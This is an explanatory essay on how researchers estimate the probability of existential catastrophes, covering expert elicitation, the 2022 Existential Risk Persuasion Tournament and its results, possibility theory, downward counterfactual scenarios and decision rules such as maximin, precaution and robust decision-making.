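When analysts cannot get a probability from past events or a trusted model, they ask people to estimate one. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 66 sources that discuss how likely such hazards are. Of these, 45 per cent, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a specific model, data or analytical argument.

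### From one opinion to a structured panel

The simplest method is to ask one person for an estimate. People tend to be overconfident and to favour evidence for what they already believe, and Beard and colleagues think these biases are worse when an estimate is tied to a named person. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but few people who publish estimates mention having had such training.

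Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, examine more careful ways of estimating the probability of extinction. An assessor can divide the risk into threats that do not overlap, then estimate how likely each is to happen and to kill everyone. Or the assessor can judge each piece of evidence separately and combine the judgements with a formula. For example, they might think that human adaptability gives 30 per cent support to survival over the next thousand years and 10 per cent to extinction, leaving 60 per cent uncommitted. An assessor can also imagine as many routes to extinction as possible and estimate what share of all futures they make up. These techniques let other people find the step they disagree with, but Beard and colleagues thought that nobody studying existential risk had yet applied any of them well.

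A survey pools many opinions, usually by taking the median, or middle, answer. Pooling tends to cancel out independent errors but not shared ones. Researchers in a small field may share errors because they read the same papers and often fill in surveys at the same conferences.

Medians can also be inconsistent with one another. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that someone will build superintelligent AI and the chance that, if built, it would kill everyone. The first says 90 and 2 per cent, the second 50 and 50, and the third 10 and 40. The median answers are 50 and 40 per cent, which multiply to a 20 per cent chance of extinction by this route. But multiplying each expert's own two estimates gives 1.8, 25 and 4 per cent, and the median of those is 4 per cent.

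The median is also unaffected by how extreme the outlying answers are. If nine people say 0.1 per cent and one says 20 per cent, the median is 0.1 per cent and the mean is about 2.1 per cent. Beard and colleagues mention studies in which giving outlying opinions more weight worked better than plain averaging.

Another option is to give more weight to forecasters with a good record. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, asked more than 2,000 people to forecast world events. Some of them, whom the project called superforecasters, consistently did better than specialists and professional intelligence analysts. Their accuracy fell significantly on questions more than a year ahead, which seriously limits their usefulness for questions about the next century.

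The Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, also has experts exchange reasons. They answer separately, a facilitator sends them an anonymous summary of their answers and reasons, and they revise their answers in further rounds. The aim is usually consensus, so some experts may move towards the group's answer just to help reach agreement. The newer IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) does not aim for consensus. Participants debate their estimates directly and then submit final ones anonymously.

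A skilled interviewer can also help. David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and they disputed that this could happen. He challenged them to give a fundamental reason why it was impossible, then asked what properties such a disease would need. After that, most of them gave useful and fairly consistent answers. One still called it impossible, but now explained that public health services would always stop the disease in time.

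### How two reviews rate the methods

Tonn and Stiefel complained that no existing estimate of extinction risk was based on a rigorous method. Their criteria for judging methods included the effort required, transparency, credibility with academics and policymakers, and accuracy in other fields. They recommended combining several methods.

Beard and colleagues judged methods by four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence, and uncertainty is how well it handles what nobody knows. Accessibility is whether a small research group could apply it, and utility is whether its results would help people set priorities and convince those who need to act.

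| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments, such as the doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
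| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Every method scores low or very low on at least one criterion. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a summary of Seth Baum's reply, notes that methods tend to be hard to use when they do well on the other three criteria. Beard and colleagues advise researchers to choose whatever suits their purpose and resources, but think researchers should use structured discussion much more. They are wary of Tonn and Stiefel's suggestion that a panel should see the results of every method before making a final judgement, because this could blend different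 perspectives into one and add bias.

Beard and colleagues are more critical of how researchers use the methods. They found that many did not explain their reasoning or state their uncertainty, even where this would have taken little effort. They put this down mainly to reputation, since a researcher who admits to doubt may seem less credible.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Two years after that review, Tetlock, the economist Ezra Karger and their colleagues organised a structured discussion, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other relevant subjects.

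Over four stages, participants refined their forecasts and wrote their reasons while discussing the questions in teams. Each team summarised its main arguments, but members kept their own forecasts. The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that persuaded others.

A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the world's population below 5,000, but not existential catastrophes that leave more survivors. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

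| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, measured in percentage points. The ratios between their estimates were similar, however, with the experts' figure for extinction about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear weapons. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, so some of the disagreement may be about how fragile humanity is in general.

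The groups agreed more about priorities. When the organisers asked each group how it would divide an extra 10,000 dollars among the risks, both gave AI the largest share.

### Why few people changed their minds

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports minimal convergence between the experts and the superforecasters. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the two groups would combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction and converge on good forecasts.

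Some participants blamed the format. They wrote comments to mostly anonymous teammates, sometimes waited more than a week for a reply, and had too many questions to discuss the main disagreements in depth. According to a reader of the institute's announcement, 51 per cent of the experts and 19 per cent of the superforecasters dropped out.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a psychological explanation for the participants' continued disagreement. Four months of exchanging arguments should have brought participants closer together if they had been carefully weighing faint clues about the distant future. They may instead have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which people do more freely when they run little risk of soon being proved embarrassingly wrong. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the participants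 most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

The second finding is evidence of a bias, but the first can be explained without one. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after several decades should make ordinary short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones. The evidence may also have been too weak for even careful reasoners to agree, as often happens with unprecedented catastrophes.

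### Forecasts that nobody can score

Tournaments usually reward accuracy with a rule such as the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecast of a 6 per cent chance of extinction by then scores 0.0036, a forecast of 1 per cent scores 0.0001, and a forecast of zero scores 0. If humanity dies out, nobody collects a prize, so a forecaster who cares only about the prize should say zero, whatever the real risk.

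Prediction markets, in which people trade on the outcome of an event, also cannot reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction. The forecasting platform Metaculus ran a question on extinction but had to ask users to answer it in good faith. One proposal is to trade places in survival shelters instead, which would at least be valuable after a catastrophe that left survivors.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose several substitutes for scoring long-term forecasts directly. Tournament organisers can ask about groups of early warning signs that experts expect to be closely related to the long-term danger but not to one another, so that forecasters get a score within a few years. But experts have to judge which signs to use, and if they choose badly, a high score is weak evidence about the danger.

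Another substitute, reciprocal scoring, rewards people for predicting others' forecasts. The organisers assign accurate forecasters at random to two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. Scores are available within days. If each team expects the other to try hard to find the truth, its own best estimate is also its best prediction of the other's answer.

However, both teams could also do well by settling on an obvious number. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the rules have to discourage collusion and lazy guessing. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for long-term questions, and its background material on AI provided an obvious number, since four of the seven earlier estimates it listed were 5 per cent.

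The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This would be good evidence that the risks are low if skill at predicting opinions were correlated with skill at predicting the distant future. Researchers have found a similar correlation for short-term questions, but nobody has been able to test it over decades.

Organisers can also ask conditional questions about how a forecast would change if something else happened first. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 0.2 per cent. It rose to 1 per cent when they assumed that extremely capable AI would arrive by 2070. They were still less worried than the experts, so the two groups disagreed about more than how fast AI would develop.

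A later project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent.

The answer to a question can change both groups' risk estimates substantially without bringing those estimates closer. Suppose the concerned group thinks a warning sign has a 50 per cent chance of appearing, and would put the risk at 28 per cent if it appeared and 12 per cent if it did not. The sceptics give the sign a 10 per cent chance, and would put the risk at 0.6 per cent if it appeared and about 0.07 per cent if it did not. If the sign appears, the sceptics' estimate becomes five times as high, but the gap between the groups grows from about 20 percentage points to 27. If it does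 not appear, the gap shrinks to 12 points.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025 the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*.

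Both groups underestimated progress in AI, as the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems actually achieved show.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

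Experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the same general progress in language models drove all four, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

The experts expected more of technology than the superforecasters did, and this sometimes made their forecasts worse. They predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also less accurate about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which stayed much higher than either group expected.

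Individual forecasters in both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, but they failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about slow changes or unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts no change would also predict human survival correctly every year until humanity went extinct.

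The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views of long-term risks, so the results favour neither those who expect extinction nor those who dismiss it. But the results undermine any argument that because superforecasters have better records, we should trust their lower figures, since they did no better than the experts in this tournament.

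The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. The answer will be further evidence about which group better understands the pace of AI, but it will not settle which group is right about the risk, because a generally intelligent AI system would not necessarily kill people.

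### Precision, selection and wording

Critics object that a figure such as 0.38 per cent suggests knowledge that nobody has. Even estimates based on more evidence can differ enormously. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza that used the same simple model but differed by a factor of more than ten million.

The ranges in the tournament's report could also mislead. For extinction, the upper end of each group's 95 per cent interval was only two to five times the lower end. The interval shows how precisely the sample estimates the group's median, not how unsure each forecaster was, so a thousand people who were all guessing could produce a very narrow interval.

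One remedy is to state a probability and the confidence in it separately, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The panel uses words such as "likely" for the probability of an outcome and rates its confidence by the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree.

The answers also depend on who is asked. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Experts who agree to spend months debating existential risk may already be unusually worried about it. Forecasters with strong records also disagree with each other. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, assuming no earlier catastrophe. The tournament's superforecasters gave AI about a 2 per cent chance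 of causing a catastrophe by then. The two questions differ, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

The way a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for a question about extinction when they answered in percentages. When they answered in odds, with different examples of probabilities to guide them, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for experts, because most already had considered views, and for superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but as another reader replied, even an effect a thousand times smaller would matter a great deal if it changed the estimates at all, and nobody had tested either group.

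### The probability behind a decision

Defenders of numerical estimates reply that refusing to state a probability does not avoid the need for one. Suppose a programme costing 8 billion dollars would halve the chance, p, of human extinction this century. If a government values each life at 1 million dollars and counts only the 8 billion people now alive, the programme's expected benefit is

p/2 × 8 × 10¹⁵ dollars

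This equals the cost when p is 1 in 500,000. A government that rejects the programme is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if its ministers say nobody can know the probability. If they stated a number, other people could at least challenge it.

The ministers may doubt that the programme would work, or place a lower value on lives, so their decision reflects a combination of judgements rather than a single probability. They may also reject expected value and follow a rule that does not use probabilities.

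GCRI argues that quantifying a risk is important only when it affects a decision, and that an action which reduces a risk at no cost is worth taking whatever the risk's size. In the example, the superforecasters' estimate of 1 per cent and the experts' 6 per cent both justify the programme thousands of times over, so the government does not need to settle their dispute. The public's answers of 5 per cent and 1 in 15 million are less helpful, because only the first would justify the programme.

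## Scenarios and decision rules that do without probabilities

Estimates of extinction risk vary so much that a government can defend almost any policy by choosing which estimate to use. Some sociologists, philosophers and risk analysts prefer not to use such estimates. They ask what could happen, look for evidence that it really could, and choose between policies by rules that need no probabilities.

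### Possible rather than probable

The sociologist Lee Clarke (2005), in *Worst Cases*, defends what he calls possibilistic thinking, which emphasises consequences over probabilities. Airline passengers know that crashes are very rare, but they also know what would happen if their plane had serious trouble at thirty thousand feet. Clarke thinks it is reasonable to worry about both. He also notes that people buy life insurance although they will probably not die today.

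Neither example requires us to give up probabilities. Insurers set premiums from tables of how many people die at each age, and an expected value calculation also accounts for how bad a crash would be. Clarke's later article *Possibilistic thinking* makes a better argument, that there are too few large disasters to give a meaningful distribution. Even there, he wants possibilistic thinking to complement probabilities, not replace them.

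A single probability can also hide how little its author knows. *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) compares a statistician who has flipped a fair coin a hundred times with a pundit predicting a match between two obscure teams that have never met. Both say 50:50, but only the statistician has evidence for it. A defender of probability can reply that the two would respond differently to new evidence. If 50 of the hundred flips were heads, Laplace's rule gives 50 per cent, and one more head raises this only to 50.5 per cent. By the same rule, one win would raise the pundit's estimate for the winning team to 67 per cent. But a minister who is told only "50 per cent" cannot see this difference.

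Possibility theory gives each outcome a degree of possibility, from 0 for impossible to 1 for fully possible. These degrees don't have to add up to 1, so in a match between two teams, a win for either team can be fully possible. A group of outcomes gets the highest degree of any outcome in it.

The philosopher Joel Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, thinks possibility theory suits climate predictions better than probability does. Climate models may agree because they share assumptions, though scientists often treat their agreement as a reason for greater confidence. In possibility theory, if one model is good enough to make a prediction fully possible, nine more that agree with it don't make the prediction any more possible.

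His example is the system of Atlantic currents that carries warm water north. Models from about 2010 could simulate its collapse this century only if scientists added about ten times as much fresh water as, by the best estimates, caused past collapses. If such models rarely produce a collapse, that is poor evidence that a collapse is improbable.

Corey Dethier, another philosopher, objects that all models simplify and that this alone doesn't make them unreliable. Katzav accepts this but argues that scientists usually can't tell how much a model's known errors affect its predictions, because their main tools for working this out are the models themselves.

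### Ruling a scenario in or out

Possibilistic thinking needs a way to separate real dangers from fantasies. Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, argues that the traditional idea of possibility leads to a dilemma. If we consider only outcomes that someone has shown to be possible, we may miss the real worst case, but if we consider everything that nobody has disproved, we have to take fantasies seriously.

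His solution is to distinguish several kinds of possibility. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (Betz, 2016) calls a possibility verified if we have shown that it is consistent with what we know, and falsified if we have shown that what we know excludes it. Verifying a possibility doesn't mean showing that it will happen. Many scenarios have been neither verified nor falsified.

The 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere tried to show by calculation that this was impossible, so it needed no record of past ignitions. But the calculation could have contained a mistake, and someone who refuses to put a probability on that mistake still has to decide whether to trust the calculation.

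Past evidence can help show that a scenario is worth considering. Before 2011, Japanese earthquake models for the Tohoku region assumed a maximum magnitude of 8.2, largely because of a respected theory about old tectonic plates. But an earthquake in 869 had left tsunami deposits over a wide area, and at a meeting in 2007 someone suggested that its magnitude might have been around 9. The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0 and killed about 20,000 people. *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (Woo, 2019) argues that the mere possibility of magnitude 9 was reason enough for nuclear power companies to consider reviewing their precautions.

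Katzav thinks that Betz's test for verifying a possibility is too demanding, because nobody can check a climate prediction against everything scientists know. But he rejects the idea that anything we can't exclude is possible. He imagines a six-year-old who suspects that a neighbour, also six, hacked into an offline computer game while the computer was switched off. The first child knows nothing that excludes this, but only because they know so little about hacking.

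Katzav counts an outcome as possible if we don't know that it won't happen and it is consistent with knowledge that at least roughly captures the relevant circumstances and the laws or mechanisms at work. A supervolcanic eruption this century passes this test, because such eruptions have happened, though rarely. He thinks a large rise in sea level this century from collapsing Antarctic ice cliffs does not yet pass, because the evidence for the mechanism is limited and conflicting. Giving both events a low probability would hide this difference.

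### How a past event could have been worse

Woo, who works on catastrophe risk for insurers, searches history for neglected scenarios using downward counterfactuals, which are thoughts about how a past event could have turned out worse. Analysts start with a real event and ask what would have increased the losses by, say, 10 per cent. They then look for larger increases until nobody can think of another plausible one. Woo recommends doing this in a group, with each person suggesting a change in turn.

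He uses the method to show how someone could have anticipated the attacks of 11 September 2001.

1. In October 1999 an EgyptAir flight from New York crashed into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board. Woo treats the pilot's actions as deliberate.
2. The losses would have been greater if the plane had crashed nearer the coast and also killed people in boats.
3. They would have been greater still if it had come down on Queens, a borough of New York City, soon after take-off. Another airliner crashed there by accident in November 2001.
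4. The pilot could have turned back and flown into a Manhattan skyscraper. There was a precedent for this idea, because in 1994 Algerian terrorists had planned to bring a hijacked airliner down over the Eiffel Tower.

Each step is easy to follow, but Woo knew where the search had to end. An analyst in 1999 could have imagined a worse crash in many other ways, such as one at a stadium, a chemical plant or a crowded ferry. If there were ten plausible changes at each of the last three steps, the search would produce 1,000 scenarios, with nothing to show which deserved attention. Bostrom's warning about "good-story bias", which Beard and Torres discuss in connection with fiction, also applies. People may prefer exciting scenarios and dismiss dull ones as far-fetched.

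Woo says the method can show that something is possible but not when it will happen, according to Temblor's *To find a Black Swan event, think about the unthinkable*. A fair test would be to list scenarios in advance and see whether later disasters were on the list. Woo and Johnson argue in *Stochastic Modeling of Possible Pasts to Illuminate Future Risk* that imagining a worse version of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015 would have left the world better prepared for COVID-19, but this is also a judgement made after the event.

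*Modeling Downward Counterfactual Events* (2020) makes the search more manageable by having analysts decide beforehand which changes to allow and when to stop. In the strictest version, no change may make the event less probable. One of the paper's cases is the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, which happened during a typhoon. When the eruption was moved a few days earlier in a computer model, the ash over Singapore, more than 2,000 kilometres away, rose to over five times the limit for safe flying. The typhoon's arrival had previously seemed like bad luck, because earlier researchers thought it had helped to spread the ash. The volcano had been showing signs of unrest for months, so the earlier date was no less likely than the real one.

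The strict version doesn't need exact probabilities, but someone still has to judge which of two versions of an event is more likely. The method also has little evidence to draw on when a technology is new, because no past event resembles the one we fear.

### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom builds a scenario by changing a fact of physics rather than the details of an event. Making a nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so difficult to produce that only states have done it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could release atomic energy by passing an electric current through metal placed between two sheets of glass.

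A single person could then destroy a city. If one person in ten million were willing, there would be about 800 such people in a world of 8 billion. Police can't stop every murder, so governments would have had to choose between losing cities and imposing extreme controls on ordinary materials and everybody's behaviour. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colours. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has not yet drawn one mainly because it has been lucky.

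The thought experiment shows that our safety has depended partly on a fact that nobody chose and that physicists didn't know until they did the research. It also shows that institutions able to control a few governments might fail against millions of individuals.

Bostrom's easy-bomb thought experiment cannot show that the urn contains a black ball. The bomb is physically impossible, so it fails Katzav's test, whereas Woo's alternative histories could have happened. Someone worried about a real counterpart, such as a deadly virus that an amateur could make, needs separate evidence that it is feasible. Even then, the thought experiment would not settle whether mass surveillance is the right response, since a government with that much power could itself cause an existential catastrophe.

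### Extreme climate scenarios

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues called for research on worst cases in which climate change leads to the collapse of societies worldwide or even human extinction. They argued that scientists had neglected these outcomes. Text searches had found that reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change discussed warming of at least 3 °C less often than its likelihood would justify. Kemp and colleagues proposed studying mass deaths, mass extinctions and how climate damage could combine with war, political instability and other dangers.

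In a published reply, Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie agreed that catastrophic risks deserve study, but disputed that researchers neglect extreme scenarios. Many climate studies already assume very high emissions, which the three consider implausible. They also warned against overstating the danger. Kemp and colleagues answered that the catastrophic risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study.

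Both sides may be right about the literature, because "extreme" can describe emissions, temperatures or consequences. A study that assumes enormous emissions but calculates only crop yields is little help in judging whether hungry countries would go to war. High warming could also follow from moderate emissions if the climate is more sensitive than scientists expect, so showing that a scenario's emissions are implausible doesn't rule out its temperature.

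### Three decision rules

Suppose a government has to decide how to regulate research that alters viruses. The research could help stop a natural pandemic, but a laboratory accident could also start a pandemic. The table gives invented values for each policy in four scenarios. In the last scenario, vacuum decay from a distant galaxy is about to destroy the Earth whatever the government does.

| Policy | No emergency | Laboratory accident | Natural pandemic | Unavoidable extinction |
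|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted research | 100 | 10 | 90 | 3 |
| A few secure laboratories | 90 | 50 | 70 | 2 |
| Ban | 80 | 80 | 55 | 1 |

#### Maximin

Maximin means choosing the policy with the best worst case. In the first three scenarios, the worst results are 10 for unrestricted research, 50 for secure laboratories and 55 for a ban, so a government following this rule would ban the research. Compared with secure laboratories, a ban is 10 units worse with no emergency and 15 units worse in a natural pandemic, but its worst case is 5 units better.

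When we include the fourth scenario, the worst results become 3, 2 and 1. Maximin now favours unrestricted research, because people would get slightly more out of the little time they had left. Bostrom makes this objection in his 2013 paper, which contrasts maximin with maxipok. No action can remove all existential risk, so every option has extinction as its worst case. Maximin would then choose whatever is best if extinction is imminent, which Bostrom says implies that we should all start partying.

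A refinement called leximin compares the second-worst results if the worst are equal. It would again select the ban if all three policies scored exactly 0 in the last column, but not if one policy made humanity's final days even slightly better.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids the problem by restricting when maximin applies. The outcomes must be realistic, and we must either lack probabilities or have good reason to distrust them. We must also care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the alternatives must carry unacceptable dangers. Unavoidable extinction is not realistic enough, so we can ignore the last column.

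#### Precaution

A precautionary principle has three parts: a harm to avoid, enough evidence to take it seriously, and a remedy. Many versions also require the remedy to be proportionate, meaning it must not be worse than the threat and should have as few side effects as possible.

If we count any result below 20 as a catastrophe, unrestricted research could cause one through a laboratory accident, which is plausible. Both other policies avoid the catastrophe. Of these two, secure laboratories sacrifice less in the other scenarios, so they are the proportionate choice. Vacuum decay doesn't affect the decision, partly because no remedy exists.

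It is difficult to decide how much evidence is enough. Supporters often accept weaker evidence for worse harms, but only above some minimum, since otherwise any sufficiently horrible story would justify precautions. Critics object that this makes decisions too sensitive to the minimum. If the evidence for a laboratory accident fell just below it, the government would switch from requiring secure laboratories to imposing no restrictions.

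Doubts about the evidence create another puzzle. Suppose a model gives a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and we have 50 per cent confidence in the model. Multiplying the two gives 10 per cent, so the less we trust the model, the less cautious we should apparently be. J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson find this counterintuitive, because the truth could be worse than the model's estimate. Ord and colleagues' formula would also include the chance of disaster if the model is wrong. If that chance is 30 per cent, the total is 25 per cent, which is higher than the model's figure. This calculation still uses probabilities, but some defenders of precaution accept rough ones and object mainly to precise estimates that hide how weak the evidence is.

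#### Robust decision-making

In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes robust decision-making as a way to make better decisions without better predictions. Analysts test each policy against many plausible futures, often with a computer, and look for the conditions in which it does badly. They can then try to improve the policy.

In the table, the secure-laboratories policy has its worst result after an accident. Suppose regular tests of people living nearby would catch an outbreak early, raising that result from 50 to 70 but lowering the results in the other two plausible scenarios by 3 units each. The improved policy scores 87, 70 and 67. Its worst result is better than the ban's, so maximin would favour it too, but maximin gives no reason to look for it.

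The analysts still have to choose which futures to test. If they count how many of those futures a policy handles well, they are in effect treating each one as equally important. Betz notes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's similar point that where we draw the line between possible and impossible can influence a decision as much as the rule we use.

### Combining methods

In *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, Wright finds fundamental weaknesses in every forecasting method reviewed, including expert judgement, statistics, Delphi and prediction markets. This is a reason to combine methods with different weaknesses. Analysts could use downward counterfactuals to find scenarios, Katzav's test to discard some of them, and a fault tree or a panel of experts to estimate how likely the rest are. Several methods identifying the same danger is better evidence than one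 method alone, provided they don't share a mistake.

But combining methods doesn't resolve disagreements between them. Suppose the experts put the chances of a laboratory accident and a natural pandemic at 1 per cent each. If we ignore vacuum decay, the expected values of the three original policies are about 99 for unrestricted research, 89 for secure laboratories and 80 for a ban. A minister would then choose unrestricted research under expected value, secure laboratories under precaution and a ban under maximin. If the minister can choose the method after seeing the results, they can justify any of the three policies.

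Weighting each method would produce an answer, but the weights need a justification, and no method has a record of predicting existential catastrophes. Another solution is to agree in advance to use expected value where the probabilities are reliable and precaution where they are not, but some cases are borderline. For example, past escapes of viruses from laboratories give some basis for estimating how often escapes happen, but they may be of little use for estimating the chance that an altered virus would escape and kill millions.
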